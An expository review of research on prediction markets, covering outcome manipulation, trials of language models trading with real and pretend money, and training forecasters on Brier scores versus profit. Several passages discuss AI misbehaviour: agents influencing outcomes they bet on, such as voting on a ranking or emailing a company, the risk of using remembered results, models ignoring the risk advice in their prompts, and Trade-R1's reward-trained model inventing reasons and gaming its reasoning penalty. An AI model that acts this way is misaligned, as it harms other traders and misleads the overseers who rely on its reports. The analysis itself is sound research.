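*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) tests whether opposing traders cancel each other out, using a model of employees who bet on whether their project will meet its deadline. The employees are risk-averse, start with different opinions and receive private information. Each can also work to help or hinder the project, which shifts the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each further unit of work is a greater burden than the last.

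In equilibrium, the optimists buy Yes and help the project, while the pessimists buy No and hinder it. Some of their effort cancels out, but usually not all of it, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability more when it is near 50%. A shift of 0.2 raises 50% to 55%, but 90% only to about 92%. If two traders are equally risk-averse, the one whose belief is nearer 50% gains more from each unit of effort and so pushes harder. This is the optimist when the price is below 50 cents and the pessimist when it is above. Together they pull the project towards even odds, but never past them. A forecaster with a Brier-based reward would instead push it towards certainty.

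This way of measuring effort also weakens the case for manipulating long shots, because raising a probability from 5% to 10% takes more effort than raising it from 50% to 55%. A shift of 0.2 in log-odds gains about 21 cents per dollar staked on a 5-cent contract and 10 cents on a 50-cent contract. The 5-cent contract still gains more per dollar, but about twice as much instead of ten times.

The price in this model remains a meaningful probability. It reflects all traders' private information and manipulation, so an executive can use it to forecast the project even though the market has altered the project. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that this result depends on a special assumption that traders' appetite for risk doesn't change with their wealth. If it does change, they expect manipulation to bias the price as a measure of probability.

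The model also assumes that all traders know the others can manipulate the outcome, and that hindering the project is exactly as hard as helping it. Both assumptions seem unlikely to hold on a public exchange. Delaying a project is usually easier than finishing it on time, which would give the pessimists an advantage.

### Traders who decide the outcome together

People who control an outcome can also cooperate at the market's expense. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) introduces a game for two players, Alice and Bob, which Chakraborty and Das analyse further in *Trading On A Rigged Game*. The game resembles an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings that students would give their instructors.

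Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of an instructor. Alice trades first, in a market like Hanson's that opens at 50 cents. Bob trades next, unless he misses his turn. Both then vote 0 or 1, and each contract pays the average of their votes in dollars, so it is worth nothing, 50 cents or $1. Bob votes honestly if he didn't trade, but a player who did trade casts whichever vote makes the most money.

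Alice always does best to vote for the side she bought, whatever Bob does. Bob can work out her vote from her trade, and because he controls the only other vote, he knows the outcome before he trades. Suppose Alice has raised the price to 80 cents, under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000. If Bob votes 1, the contract pays $1, and he makes $223 by raising the price to $1. If he votes 0, the contract pays 50 cents, and he makes the same $223 by lowering the price to 50 cents. He would make more by voting against Alice if she had raised the price above 80 cents, and more by voting with her if the price were between 50 and 80 cents.

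When Bob is likely to trade, Alice stops at 80 cents, Bob raises the price to $1, and both vote 1. Alice makes $470 and Bob $223. Together they take $693, the most that the market's sponsor can lose, without communicating. Bob's opinion of the instructor doesn't affect the result. Alice's matters only because it helps her guess Bob's, which tells her which way to push the price in case he doesn't trade. The final price still predicts the vote perfectly and would earn the market a perfect Brier score, so a market's accuracy is not evidence that its traders didn't influence the outcome.

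If Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict an honest vote, and her price becomes a real forecast of the average vote. Under a quadratic scoring rule, if Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's honest vote is 1, this happens only when his chance of staying out of the market exceeds about 95%. Under the logarithmic rule, the threshold is never below 80%. Chakraborty and Das sketch an extension with more voters who never trade, and it has the same two kinds of equilibrium. They don't intend the model for large elections, where one voter has very little influence.

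Players in this game lose nothing by voting against their own opinion. In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) consider two employees who trade on a joint project and choose between high and low effort in each round, where one choice can cost more than the other. If it does, and the difference stays within a certain range, both employees work as they would have without the market and report honestly. If the choices cost the same, they may not. This is reassuring for a small company market in which the scoring rule limits everyone's stake, but less so for an exchange, where a trader can buy more contracts until the stake exceeds the cost.

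In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) try to limit how much an arbiter can gain by lying. They consider markets in which a group of arbiters, who may have placed bets, report whether the event happened. An arbiter who lies is committing resolution manipulation, which changes the official result but not the event. The gain is again the number of contracts multiplied by the change in their expected value. Under majority rule, an arbiter with the deciding vote and 10,000 contracts could gain $10,000 by lying. Freeman and colleagues instead make each contract pay the fraction of arbiters who report Yes. With ten arbiters, a single false report changes the payout by only 10 cents per contract, or $1,000 in total.

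Freeman and colleagues use trading fees to pay arbiters whose reports of the outcome match those of a randomly chosen colleague, with payments large enough to outweigh the gain from lying. This works only if each arbiter's bets are limited. The fees also help limit the number of contracts an arbiter can hold, because they keep prices away from zero, where a small budget could buy an enormous number. Freeman and colleagues recommend assigning arbiters only after trading closes, so that nobody can build a position in a market they know they will judge.

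## Frontier models trading with real money: Prediction Arena

From January 12 to March 9, 2026, Arcada Labs gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi and told them to maximise profit. All six lost money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, one of the few in which frontier models (the most capable of their time) have bet real money on event contracts without a person approving each trade.

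### How the trial worked

Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, the contract rules, its own cash and positions, and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders. The instructions in its prompt were to calculate each trade's expected profit after fees and to trade only if that profit was positive.

All six models saw the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as city temperatures, stock indices, politics and awards shows. Ordinary code, which the models couldn't override, rejected any order that the account couldn't pay for or that would put more than 15% of the account into one market. The 15% cap didn't cover groups of related bets, which could still lose together.

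The prompt described two ways to profit from buying a contract: holding it until it settled, or selling it before then at a higher price. It used the term "market-making" for the second, but the models could trade only as takers, buying at the ask and selling at the bid.

### Six losing accounts

The table gives the results on Kalshi, and on Polymarket, where the same models traded from February 9.

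| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Kalshi bets won at settlement | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
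| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

The Kalshi accounts made 2,916 trades and together lost $14,368, about 24% of their money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions mattered most, and the two models with the lowest win rates did finish last. But GLM-4.7 lost the least despite winning fewer than a third of its settled bets. Whether a win rate is profitable depends on the prices paid. Someone who buys at 10 cents and wins 20% of the time doubles their money on average, while someone who buys at 90 cents and wins 80% of the time loses money. Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the score of a random trader, which would be right only if every contract cost 50 cents.

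Prediction Arena also reports that more research did not help. Claude Opus 4.5 processed the most text per decision and did worse than Grok 4.20, which processed the least. But with only six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

The results mostly concern weather contracts, which Kalshi lists daily and settles quickly. These made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets. The models had basic web search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, says that weather forecasts by such agents need comparing with specialist numerical models, which some of the traders on the other side of these bets were presumably using. Claude Opus 4.5, the only model to settle bets in most of the other categories, won eight of its 15 political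 bets.

Grok 4.20's measured return depended heavily on the date. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, it had made 10.9%. On February 6, almost four weeks into the main trial, it was up 15.5%. Five days later, it lost several related bets in one afternoon and its account fell by 9%. It ended the trial with $7,999.

### The Polymarket accounts

On Polymarket, where the models could search the whole exchange for contracts, they lost an average of only 1.1% in four weeks. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same period, but that figure conflicts with the account values they report. The Kalshi accounts were down an average of 13.8% on February 14 and 24% on March 9. A 22.6% loss since February 9 would mean they were down less than 2% on that date. By then Gemini 3 Pro's account had been falling for four weeks, and Grok 4.1 Fast's had taken two of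 the three largest single-session drops of the trial. The 22.6% is much closer to the loss for the whole 57 days. From February 15 to March 9, the Kalshi accounts lost about 10% of their starting money, still far more than the Polymarket accounts lost.

The gap may reflect better contracts or prices on Polymarket, or less betting. Grok 4.1 Fast made no trades there, which gave it the best return of the six. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, the highest rate in the trial, but still lost money. It made only 18 trades, and five wins out of seven would give that percentage.

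Four newer models also traded for three days with pretend money. Their Polymarket results ranged from −10.06% for Claude Opus 4.6 to +6.02% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simulation filled every order, whether or not anyone would have taken the other side. These results are anecdotal, and Zhang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from them.

### Bad forecasts, trading costs or too much trading?

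Since profit is a noisy measure of forecasting, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends reporting probability scores, returns and execution costs separately. Zhang and colleagues leave comparing the models' probabilities with market prices to future work, so their results can't show how much of the loss came from bad forecasts. Trading costs were clearly high, however. The gap between bid and ask was often two to five cents. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, give the taker fee on Kalshi as 7% × p × (1 − p), or 1.75 cents for a 50-cent contract. Someone who buys at 50 cents and immediately sells at 47 therefore loses about 6.5 cents, or 13% of the stake, however good their forecast was. The models in Prediction Arena closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early.

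Arora and Malpani tested agents on recordings of four Kalshi events from January 2026. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, lost 2.77%, and a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The language model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts. Its loss per contract was smaller, at 5.3 cents against 6.2 cents for the random program. The model's main fault was trading too much, although its prompt told it to be conservative because fees were high. A simple rule that bet on prices returning to their recent average made 1.67%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event.

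In other trials, trading costs can't explain the losses. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide pretend money among ten Polymarket contracts for 50 trading days in autumn 2025, at live prices and with no trading costs. Only four models made money, and the average return was about −22%. At fair prices, free trades should break even on average, so the models either misjudged the contracts or were unlucky. Bad luck is a real possibility, because all 21 bet on the same ten contracts and often changed their bets together. On October 13, for instance, most of them switched from No to Yes on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, but gained nothing.

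*KellyBench* provides better evidence of poor forecasting. In it, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave five models a simulated season of English Premier League football, real bookmakers' odds and decades of match data. Each model played the season five times and was rewarded for growth in the logarithm of its wealth. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 7.9%, and only three of the 25 runs ended in profit. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made profit harder, but on the bets they placed, the models' probabilities were also less accurate than the odds. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because bettors choose the matches where they disagree most with the odds, and their own errors tend to be largest on those matches.

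### The size of the bets

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, measured how much the choice and size of bets matter when the forecasts stay the same. In their system, Raven-Agent, a language model can supply the probabilities, and ordinary code decides which bets to place and how much to stake. They took the forecasts that the system had made while trading on Polymarket and replayed them under different rules:

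| Rule | Return on money staked |
|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that suggests a profit | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with larger stakes where forecast and price differ more | −55.5% |
| Only bets that pass Raven-Agent's checks, $10 each | −4.7% |
| The same checked bets, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly amount | +15.9% |

Raising the stakes when the disagreement was larger led to heavy losses because the largest disagreements were often the system's mistakes. Overall, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The last two rules used the same 42 bets, so the change in stakes alone turned a small loss into a profit. Forty-two bets are too few to show that the method works, especially as some were on related events. The real account had made $53.92 over 20 predictions.

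Language models often describe the right staking rule but don't follow it. Grady and colleagues found that nearly every model in their trial discussed Kelly betting, but in seven of the 25 runs the model wrote code for it and never used it when placing bets. One of these runs ended when Kimi K2.5 accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton. Wang and colleagues say the models in Prediction Arena also frequently ignored the prompt's advice about risk, and that only the limits enforced by code restrained them.

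Price impact also limits what larger stakes can earn. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) asked seven models to bet on thousands of Polymarket contracts in February 2026 and simulated the trades using recorded order books. With stakes of up to $10, MiMo-V2-Flash made 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash made 6.2%, while the other five lost money. Both models' profits shrank sharply as the maximum stake rose towards $1,000.

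Even the 17.6% could be luck. A few bets on unlikely events, some returning more than ten times the stake, lifted the total. The average return per trade was 0.02 standard deviations above zero. Even if the model had made about 5,100 independent trades, which is more than it can have made, that average would be roughly 1.4 standard errors above zero, short of the usual threshold of two.

### Thousands of agents trading crypto

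The largest records of language models trading come from cryptocurrency. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that they built and operated. Users wrote instructions and chose settings such as risk appetite, and the model then chose the trades.

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded 12 memecoins (tokens with little purpose beyond speculation) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real money into 3,505 accounts, all run by the same Qwen model. Only 16.2% of the accounts ended in profit, and the typical one kept about 49% of its value. This was a harsh test, because every swap cost 2.3% and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest token.

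The second fleet, DXAP, traded crypto futures from June 2026, mostly with pretend money. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary retail accounts on the same exchange, not all of which were necessarily run by people. The sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well retail traders do. By late July, the fleet had lost $217,000 at a standard fee, and it would still have lost $148,000 with no fees.

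About 43% of the agents' positions were up by at least 3% at some point in their first day, and roughly half of those closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues calculate that a fixed rule of selling after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39% per position.

People and ordinary software determined much of what these agents did. The user's risk setting largely fixed how much an agent borrowed, and the agents borrowed as much in volatile markets as in calm ones. The screen that listed the biggest recent movers showed only the top three in each category, and agents picked the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth. Asking the model to calculate how far the price could fall before wiping out its stake did not change how much it bet.

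### Could the agents cheat or affect anyone else?

Zhang and colleagues write that real markets provide a ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". A model can't have memorised the result of an event that hasn't happened. But they also say that prompt engineering can't game the measure, even though they report repeatedly revising the prompt after seeing how the models failed. A developer could do the same to improve one model's profit. A model can also climb the rankings by doing nothing, as Grok 4.1 Fast did on Polymarket, or by taking large risks and getting lucky.

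Settlement by a real exchange doesn't prevent cheating either, because a trader can sometimes change the outcome. The 29 series included contracts on which AI model would top a ranking. If users' votes decide such a ranking, an agent that could vote could help its own bet win. The agents in Prediction Arena couldn't do this because the code let them use only the exchange, web search and their notes. They also couldn't mislead other traders by placing and canceling standing orders. The trial therefore tests how well models trade with a few safe tools, but it provides very little evidence about what they would do for profit with more freedom.

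Models might have been able to cheat on *KellyBench* by remembering the scores, because the matches had already taken place. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0 and that this suggested a bet, but it bet according to its statistical model instead. Under its instructions, it had to do this or be banned and lose all its money. Grady and colleagues saw no sign that models were secretly using remembered scores, but they warn that a more capable model could choose a statistical model that happened to favour the results it remembered.

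The claim that the agents had no outside effects is also too strong. Zhang and colleagues say the positions were too small compared with the market to materially move prices, but they also report that orders frequently failed because nobody was offering contracts at the required price. In a market that thin, a $1,500 position, which the 15% cap allowed, could buy every contract on offer at several prices. Models with the same prompt and contracts may also buy the same thing at the same time. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. The $14,368 that the Kalshi accounts lost also affected others, since it went to other traders and to the exchange in fees.

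### Are newer models better?

No model from the second half of 2026 traded event contracts with real money in these trials. The models in Prediction Arena are now several generations old, so their losses are weak evidence about what today's models would earn.

The nearest test of a newer model is a replay that Barton and colleagues ran in June 2026. They gave three models, including Claude Fable 5, 416 situations that their crypto agents had faced, and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best available. The shortfalls were almost identical, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as the Qwen model that most of the agents used. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent. When asked the same question three times, it changed its trade in 35% of cases, compared with at least 90% for the Qwen models. A replay of short-term crypto trades may not show a better model's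 advantages on elections or economic data, where research and reasoning could matter more.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study from November, found that some agents beat a fund that tracks the US stock market, but their trades were no better than buying random stocks from the same sectors. It also found that a single year-long run was not enough to distinguish most of the models. The ranking of six models after a 57-day trial is therefore weak evidence of which one trades best.

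### Viral claims of huge profits

Viral posts credit trading bots built on Anthropic's Claude with huge returns on Polymarket. Polymarket's public ledger shows a wallet's trades, but not whether Claude chose them. The Wall Street Journal found that Polymarket had paid for videos of simulated winning bets.

True stories of profit can also mislead if only the winners tell them. About 570 owners of DX Terminal Pro accounts could truthfully have posted that their AI agent made money, while the typical account lost half its value. In *KellyBench*, a Claude Opus 4.6 run made 21.5% and a Gemini 3.1 Pro run made 33.7%, but on average the two models lost 11.2% and 66.0%, respectively.

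Very high returns may also come from extrapolating a short-term result to a longer period, or from counting gains that nobody has made yet. Cheng and colleagues convert the simulated gains of MiMo-V2-Flash into an annual yield of 4,067%. In March 2026, Raven-Agent proposed a bet that oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month, with an "estimated monthly return" of 950.5%. The market price implied about a 35% chance of winning, while the system estimated 82%. The 950.5% figure assumed that the system's estimate was right and that it could repeat the bet at the same rate.

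The documented real-money profits are much smaller. Grok 4.20 made $1,090 in its 23-day run on Kalshi, before losing $2,001 in the main trial.

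## Models trained on Brier scores and then tested as bettors

Prediction Arena used general-purpose models that were told to make money. Developers can instead train a language model to forecast, using prediction-market questions that have already resolved, and then check whether its forecasts would have won bets. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model's Brier score was worse than that of Polymarket's prices, but simulated bets on its forecasts returned about 12%.

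### How the score trains the model

Turtel and colleagues started with 10,000 resolved Yes/No questions from Polymarket and, for each one, picked a random date when it was open. The model received the question and news headlines from before that date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability p of Yes. Its reward was the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the question resolved Yes and 0 if it resolved No. An answer with no readable probability received −1, the lowest possible reward.

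In one version of the training, the model answers each question four times, and its answers differ because it generates text partly at random. If the answers are 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, and the event happens, the rewards average −0.1025. The four rewards differ from that average by −0.10, −0.02, +0.04 and +0.08, so the program adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the last two answers more likely. If the true chance was 60%, this adjustment is a mistake. Such mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of questions, because a proper score gives the highest average reward for the true probability.

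Small changes to this procedure can undo the benefit of a proper score. The standard algorithm, GRPO, also divides each difference by the spread of the four rewards. When Turtel and colleagues kept that step, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *ALPHABET*. With many answers per question, dividing by the spread of the rewards pushes the model's forecasts toward a probability proportional to q/σ instead of q. Here q is the true probability of an outcome, and σ is the spread of the rewards when that outcome occurs. If q is 80% and the forecasts cluster around 80%, the rewards are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The target is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or 94%, and it rises further as the forecasts rise.

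Dropping the division caused other problems, such as answers that switched to Chinese or turned into gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for these. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it learned the outcomes themselves.

### Betting on 1,265 questions

The best version also trained on about 100,000 computer-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. All 1,265 test questions came from Polymarket, and their forecast dates fell after the last training question had resolved. The model's Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

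In the betting test, the model bought one contract per question: Yes if its forecast was above Polymarket's price and No if it was below. Turtel and colleagues added a cent to each purchase to approximate fees and slippage, and compared three betting rules. The strictest allowed a bet only if the expected profit exceeded the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. This error was 6.2 percentage points for the best version. A looser rule required only a positive expected profit, and the loosest required a bet on every question. At a price of 50 cents, a 60% forecast has an expected profit of nine cents and passes every rule. A 55% forecast has an expected profit of four cents and fails the strictest rule, and a 50.5% forecast passes only the loosest.

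Betting on every question made $52 on $433 staked, while using o1's forecasts made $39. The strictest rule kept almost all of the gains and skipped a set of losing bets. But Turtel and colleagues report calibration errors only for the test questions, so a real trader would have had to estimate the cut-off from earlier questions.

Each winning contract pays $1, so these totals imply about 485 wins in 1,265 bets, or 38%. The average contract cost 34 cents, which means the model often bet against the favourite. If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14, so a $52 profit would be hard to explain by chance. But many Polymarket questions depend on the same event, such as an election, which increases the effect of luck on the total.

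Nearly all of the profit came from contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, where the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, for a return of about 20%. When prices strongly favored one outcome, betting against the market did no better than chance. The error margin on the 11.8 points suggests that around half of the test questions were in the 40-to-60-cent range. Some of these may have been contracts that hardly anyone had traded, because the test excluded only those with no volume. A price near 50 cents on such a contract may reflect a lack of attention from traders more than a considered forecast.

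The simulation assumes that somebody would have sold every contract at one cent above the last quoted price. Each further cent of cost would have reduced the profit by $12.65, so a total cost of about five cents per contract would have eliminated it. In Prediction Arena, the gap between bid and ask alone was often two to five cents. Real orders can also go unfilled. In the replays by Arora and Malpani, GPT-4.1 nano had a fill rate of 66% on a football game.

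A trader hoping to make $52,000 would need about a thousand contracts on each question, so price impact would also be far larger. Other traders might notice the buying and raise their prices, and past data can't show whether they would.

### Forecasters that do their own research

Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of headlines. In 2026, several groups trained models that search for evidence themselves.

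Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecast each event on several dates, searching a news archive limited to articles available by then. Its reward for each forecast was the negative of its Brier score, with small penalties for malformed answers. On 230 later events, training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771. These scores add up the errors on every option of a question, so they are not comparable with Turtel and colleagues' scores.

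In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). They hid the tools that show market prices, so the model had to rely on research and prior knowledge. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 (lower is better). That lead is too small to mean much, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than either model. Training did improve the model's calibration and reduced its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

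Afifi and colleagues hid the market price because every model they tested moved its forecast towards the price when shown it. With prices visible, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, against 0.189 for the market, and none reliably beat it. A forecast made without the price is more useful as a second opinion, but a bettor who trusted this price-blind forecast over the market's would usually have trusted the worse one.

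The model that came closest to the market's score was trained with a reward that ignores the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with errors in their reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as agents without them. The researchers therefore had another language model grade each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Serious faults, such as invented facts, earned −1. On 126 questions that resolved between August 31 and September 5, 2026, their best model scored 0.147, compared with 0.221 for the model they started from and 0.134 for the market.

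Their test, Polymarket-Sim, does not simulate trades despite its name. The "Alpha" of −0.012 they report is a difference in Brier scores, like Foresight Arena's Alpha Score, not a financial loss.

### What a profit reward would change

Replacing the Brier score with trading profit would change what a model learns from the same questions. If the event happens and the price was 50 cents, the four earlier forecasts of 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% would all lead to buying a Yes contract and gaining 50 cents. The program would have nothing to reinforce, because no answer did better than the average. At a price of 70 cents, the two lower forecasts would lead to buying No and losing 30 cents, while the two higher ones would lead to buying Yes and gaining 30 cents. The Brier rewards are the same at either price.

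When prices are accurate, profit is also harder to learn from than the Brier score. Chance affects both rewards, but the Brier score measures the model's errors, while profit depends on the market's errors. Suppose a type of event has a 60% chance of happening. It takes about 96 such events for a 60% forecast to beat an 80% forecast on average Brier score by twice the standard error of the difference. If contracts cost 59 cents, it takes about 9,600 events to show by the same standard that Yes is a better buy than No.

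Random outcomes can slow learning even under the Brier score. Levy showed this with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, an answer of 40 became a 40% chance, and the model's reward depended on a random Yes or No drawn with that probability. One run's results ended closer to those from training on the true answers, and another's ended closer to those from training with no useful reward. Levy's market-price targets avoid much of this noise but teach the model the market's mistakes.

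A model trained on profit would control the size of its bets, so one large bet could outweigh hundreds of small ones. A Brier score lies between 0 and 1, which limits how far one surprising outcome can shift the model. Profit would also depend on selling early, waiting for a better price and splitting up orders. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites this mixture of skills as a reason to test forecasters on Brier scores. An owner who wants money may want the model to learn all of these skills, but the account balance won't show which improved.

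Another option is to train the forecaster on a proper score and use a formula for the betting. Gu and colleagues tested their betting formulas on Kalshi for a month, using real money and an AI forecasting agent. They call the returns very encouraging but preliminary, and warn readers not to treat them as trading advice.

### Models trained on trading returns

No published study appears to have trained a language model on its profits from prediction markets. The training methods that *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes for event forecasters use outcomes, forecasting scores or market prices. Researchers have used returns to train models that trade other assets, mainly shares.

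*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to pick Chinese shares from daily news. In the simplest version, the reward was the picks' return above the Chinese index over the next ten days, after trading costs. The table shows simulated results for July to October 2025, a period outside the training data.

| Reward | Return, Chinese shares | Return, US shares | Hallucination rate, Chinese shares |
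|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 16.9% | 0.019 |
| Market return only | 37.6% | 12.6% | 0.225 |
| Return plus a score for reasoning | 39.4% | 11.4% | 0.004 |
| Return scaled by the reasoning score | 37.8% | 15.3% | 0.001 |
| Share index, for comparison | 17.9% | 10.4% | – |

Training on returns alone raised profits in the market the model had trained on, lowered them in the other market and made the model's explanations much less reliable. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised which shares were rising and invented reasons for buying them. Rewarding sound reasoning fixed the explanations, as judged by another language model, but no trained version beat the untrained one on US shares. The test also lasted only four months, while markets were rising.

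Sun and colleagues first set the reward to the return multiplied by a reasoning score s between 0 and 1, so bad reasoning made a loss smaller. The model's average reasoning score was 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones, and they interpret this as an attempt to escape the penalty. Their final version multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, so better reasoning always raises the reward.

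Other developers have also avoided using raw profit alone. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model to choose among five actions, from strong sell to strong buy, and rewards it using labels based on later returns adjusted for volatility. Its developers considered training on market outcomes from the start unstable, so they first taught the model to write structured analyses backed by evidence. In a three-month simulation, the full version made 8.1% on Nvidia, 5.8% on Apple and 2.4% on Microsoft. A version trained only by reinforcement learning made 3.3%, 4.0% and −0.2%. *Alpha-R1* (2025) combines returns above a benchmark with another model's assessment of the reasoning. *AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses market feedback to train an agent that also decides what information to look up, and reports better results than earlier systems.

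A trading system can also be tuned for profit without changing its language model. *M3FT* (2026) uses profit to train small networks that take the language model's analysis as an input and set the positions. *EvolveTrade* (2026) uses trading results to rewrite the language model's prompt, though its cost estimates leave out slippage and market impact.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did include price impact. They trained small language models in a simulated market where each trader knows an asset's value v and chooses an order size x. The trader earns (v − p)x, where p is the price, and larger orders move the price against the trader. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, could settle into setting its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt. It did the same when trading alone, although the best order size depends on the competition.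 Training on profit had taught the model a profitable habit but not how to judge its effect on the price.

### Old questions and live markets

A model that trains on resolved questions can't change the outcomes, whether its reward is a Brier score or a profit calculated from old prices. It can increase its reward only by forecasting or betting better, or by cheating and finding out the answer. To prevent this, Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove search results dated after the forecast and have another language model check the remaining results.

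In a live market, the agent's actions can change the price and sometimes the outcome of the event. Suppose an agent buys Yes on a company making an announcement and emails the company to urge it to go ahead, and the contract pays out. Training on that profit makes both the purchase and the email more likely, whether or not the email had any effect.

The agent's tools matter as well as the timing. FutureWorld, covered in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, trains a model on open questions and rewards it once they resolve. A model that can only search and report a probability has little influence on the event, unless people act on its forecast. Rewarding forecasts that match the market price, as Levy does, would be riskier with an agent that could trade, because it could buy until the price matched its forecast.

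Training on live markets is also slower, and the results are harder to learn from. On an old question, the training program can check four answers against the same outcome, but four copies of an agent trading the same live contract would compete for the same offers and change the price for one another. Developers therefore have practical reasons to train on old data first. A model trained that way has not practiced influencing events for profit, but it could still try once it trades live, using what it learned about market manipulation from its original training text.

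## Arbitrage and other profits that need no forecast

Some trading bots make money without estimating probabilities. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that Polymarket traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. A stricter count the following year found far less. Arbitrage is only one of several ways to profit without a forecast.

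### Two kinds of arbitrage

Suppose Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42 cents. Buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1 whatever happens. The same approach works for a set of contracts of which exactly one will pay, such as one for each candidate in an election. If Yes contracts in a three-candidate election cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, buying all three costs 95 cents and pays $1. If the Yes prices add up to more than $1, the trader can buy No on every candidate instead. Saguillo and colleagues call all of these trades "market rebalancing".

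Their second kind, "combinatorial arbitrage", uses separate markets that are logically linked. One market might be on which party will win a state, and another on the margin of victory. Suppose Yes on a Democratic win costs 40 cents in the first market, and the contracts for every possible Republican margin cost 55 cents in total in the second. If only those two parties can win, buying one of each contract costs 95 cents and pays $1.

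Both kinds carry some risk because the orders go through one at a time. If the first order fills and the price for the next one then rises, the trader is left with an ordinary bet.

### Using a language model to find linked markets

Adding up prices takes only simple code, but finding linked markets requires understanding what the contracts mean. Saguillo and colleagues gave the questions from two markets to a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it to list every combination of outcomes that could occur. Two unrelated markets with three outcomes each have nine possible combinations, so a shorter list means that the markets are linked. The model handled long lists of questions poorly, so the researchers reduced each market to its four most traded outcomes plus "anything else". They compared only markets on the same topic that ended on the same day.

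The researchers drew 46,360 pairs from political markets ending on the day of the 2024 US election. The model labelled 1,576 pairs as linked, and ordinary code found that 374 of those fitted the definition of combinatorial arbitrage. The researchers checked the 374 by hand and kept 13. In most of the others, one result only made the other more likely, as with winning a swing state and winning the presidency, or the model had confused two different votes. A bot that traded on the 374 pairs would usually have risked a loss, because most of them did not guarantee a profit.

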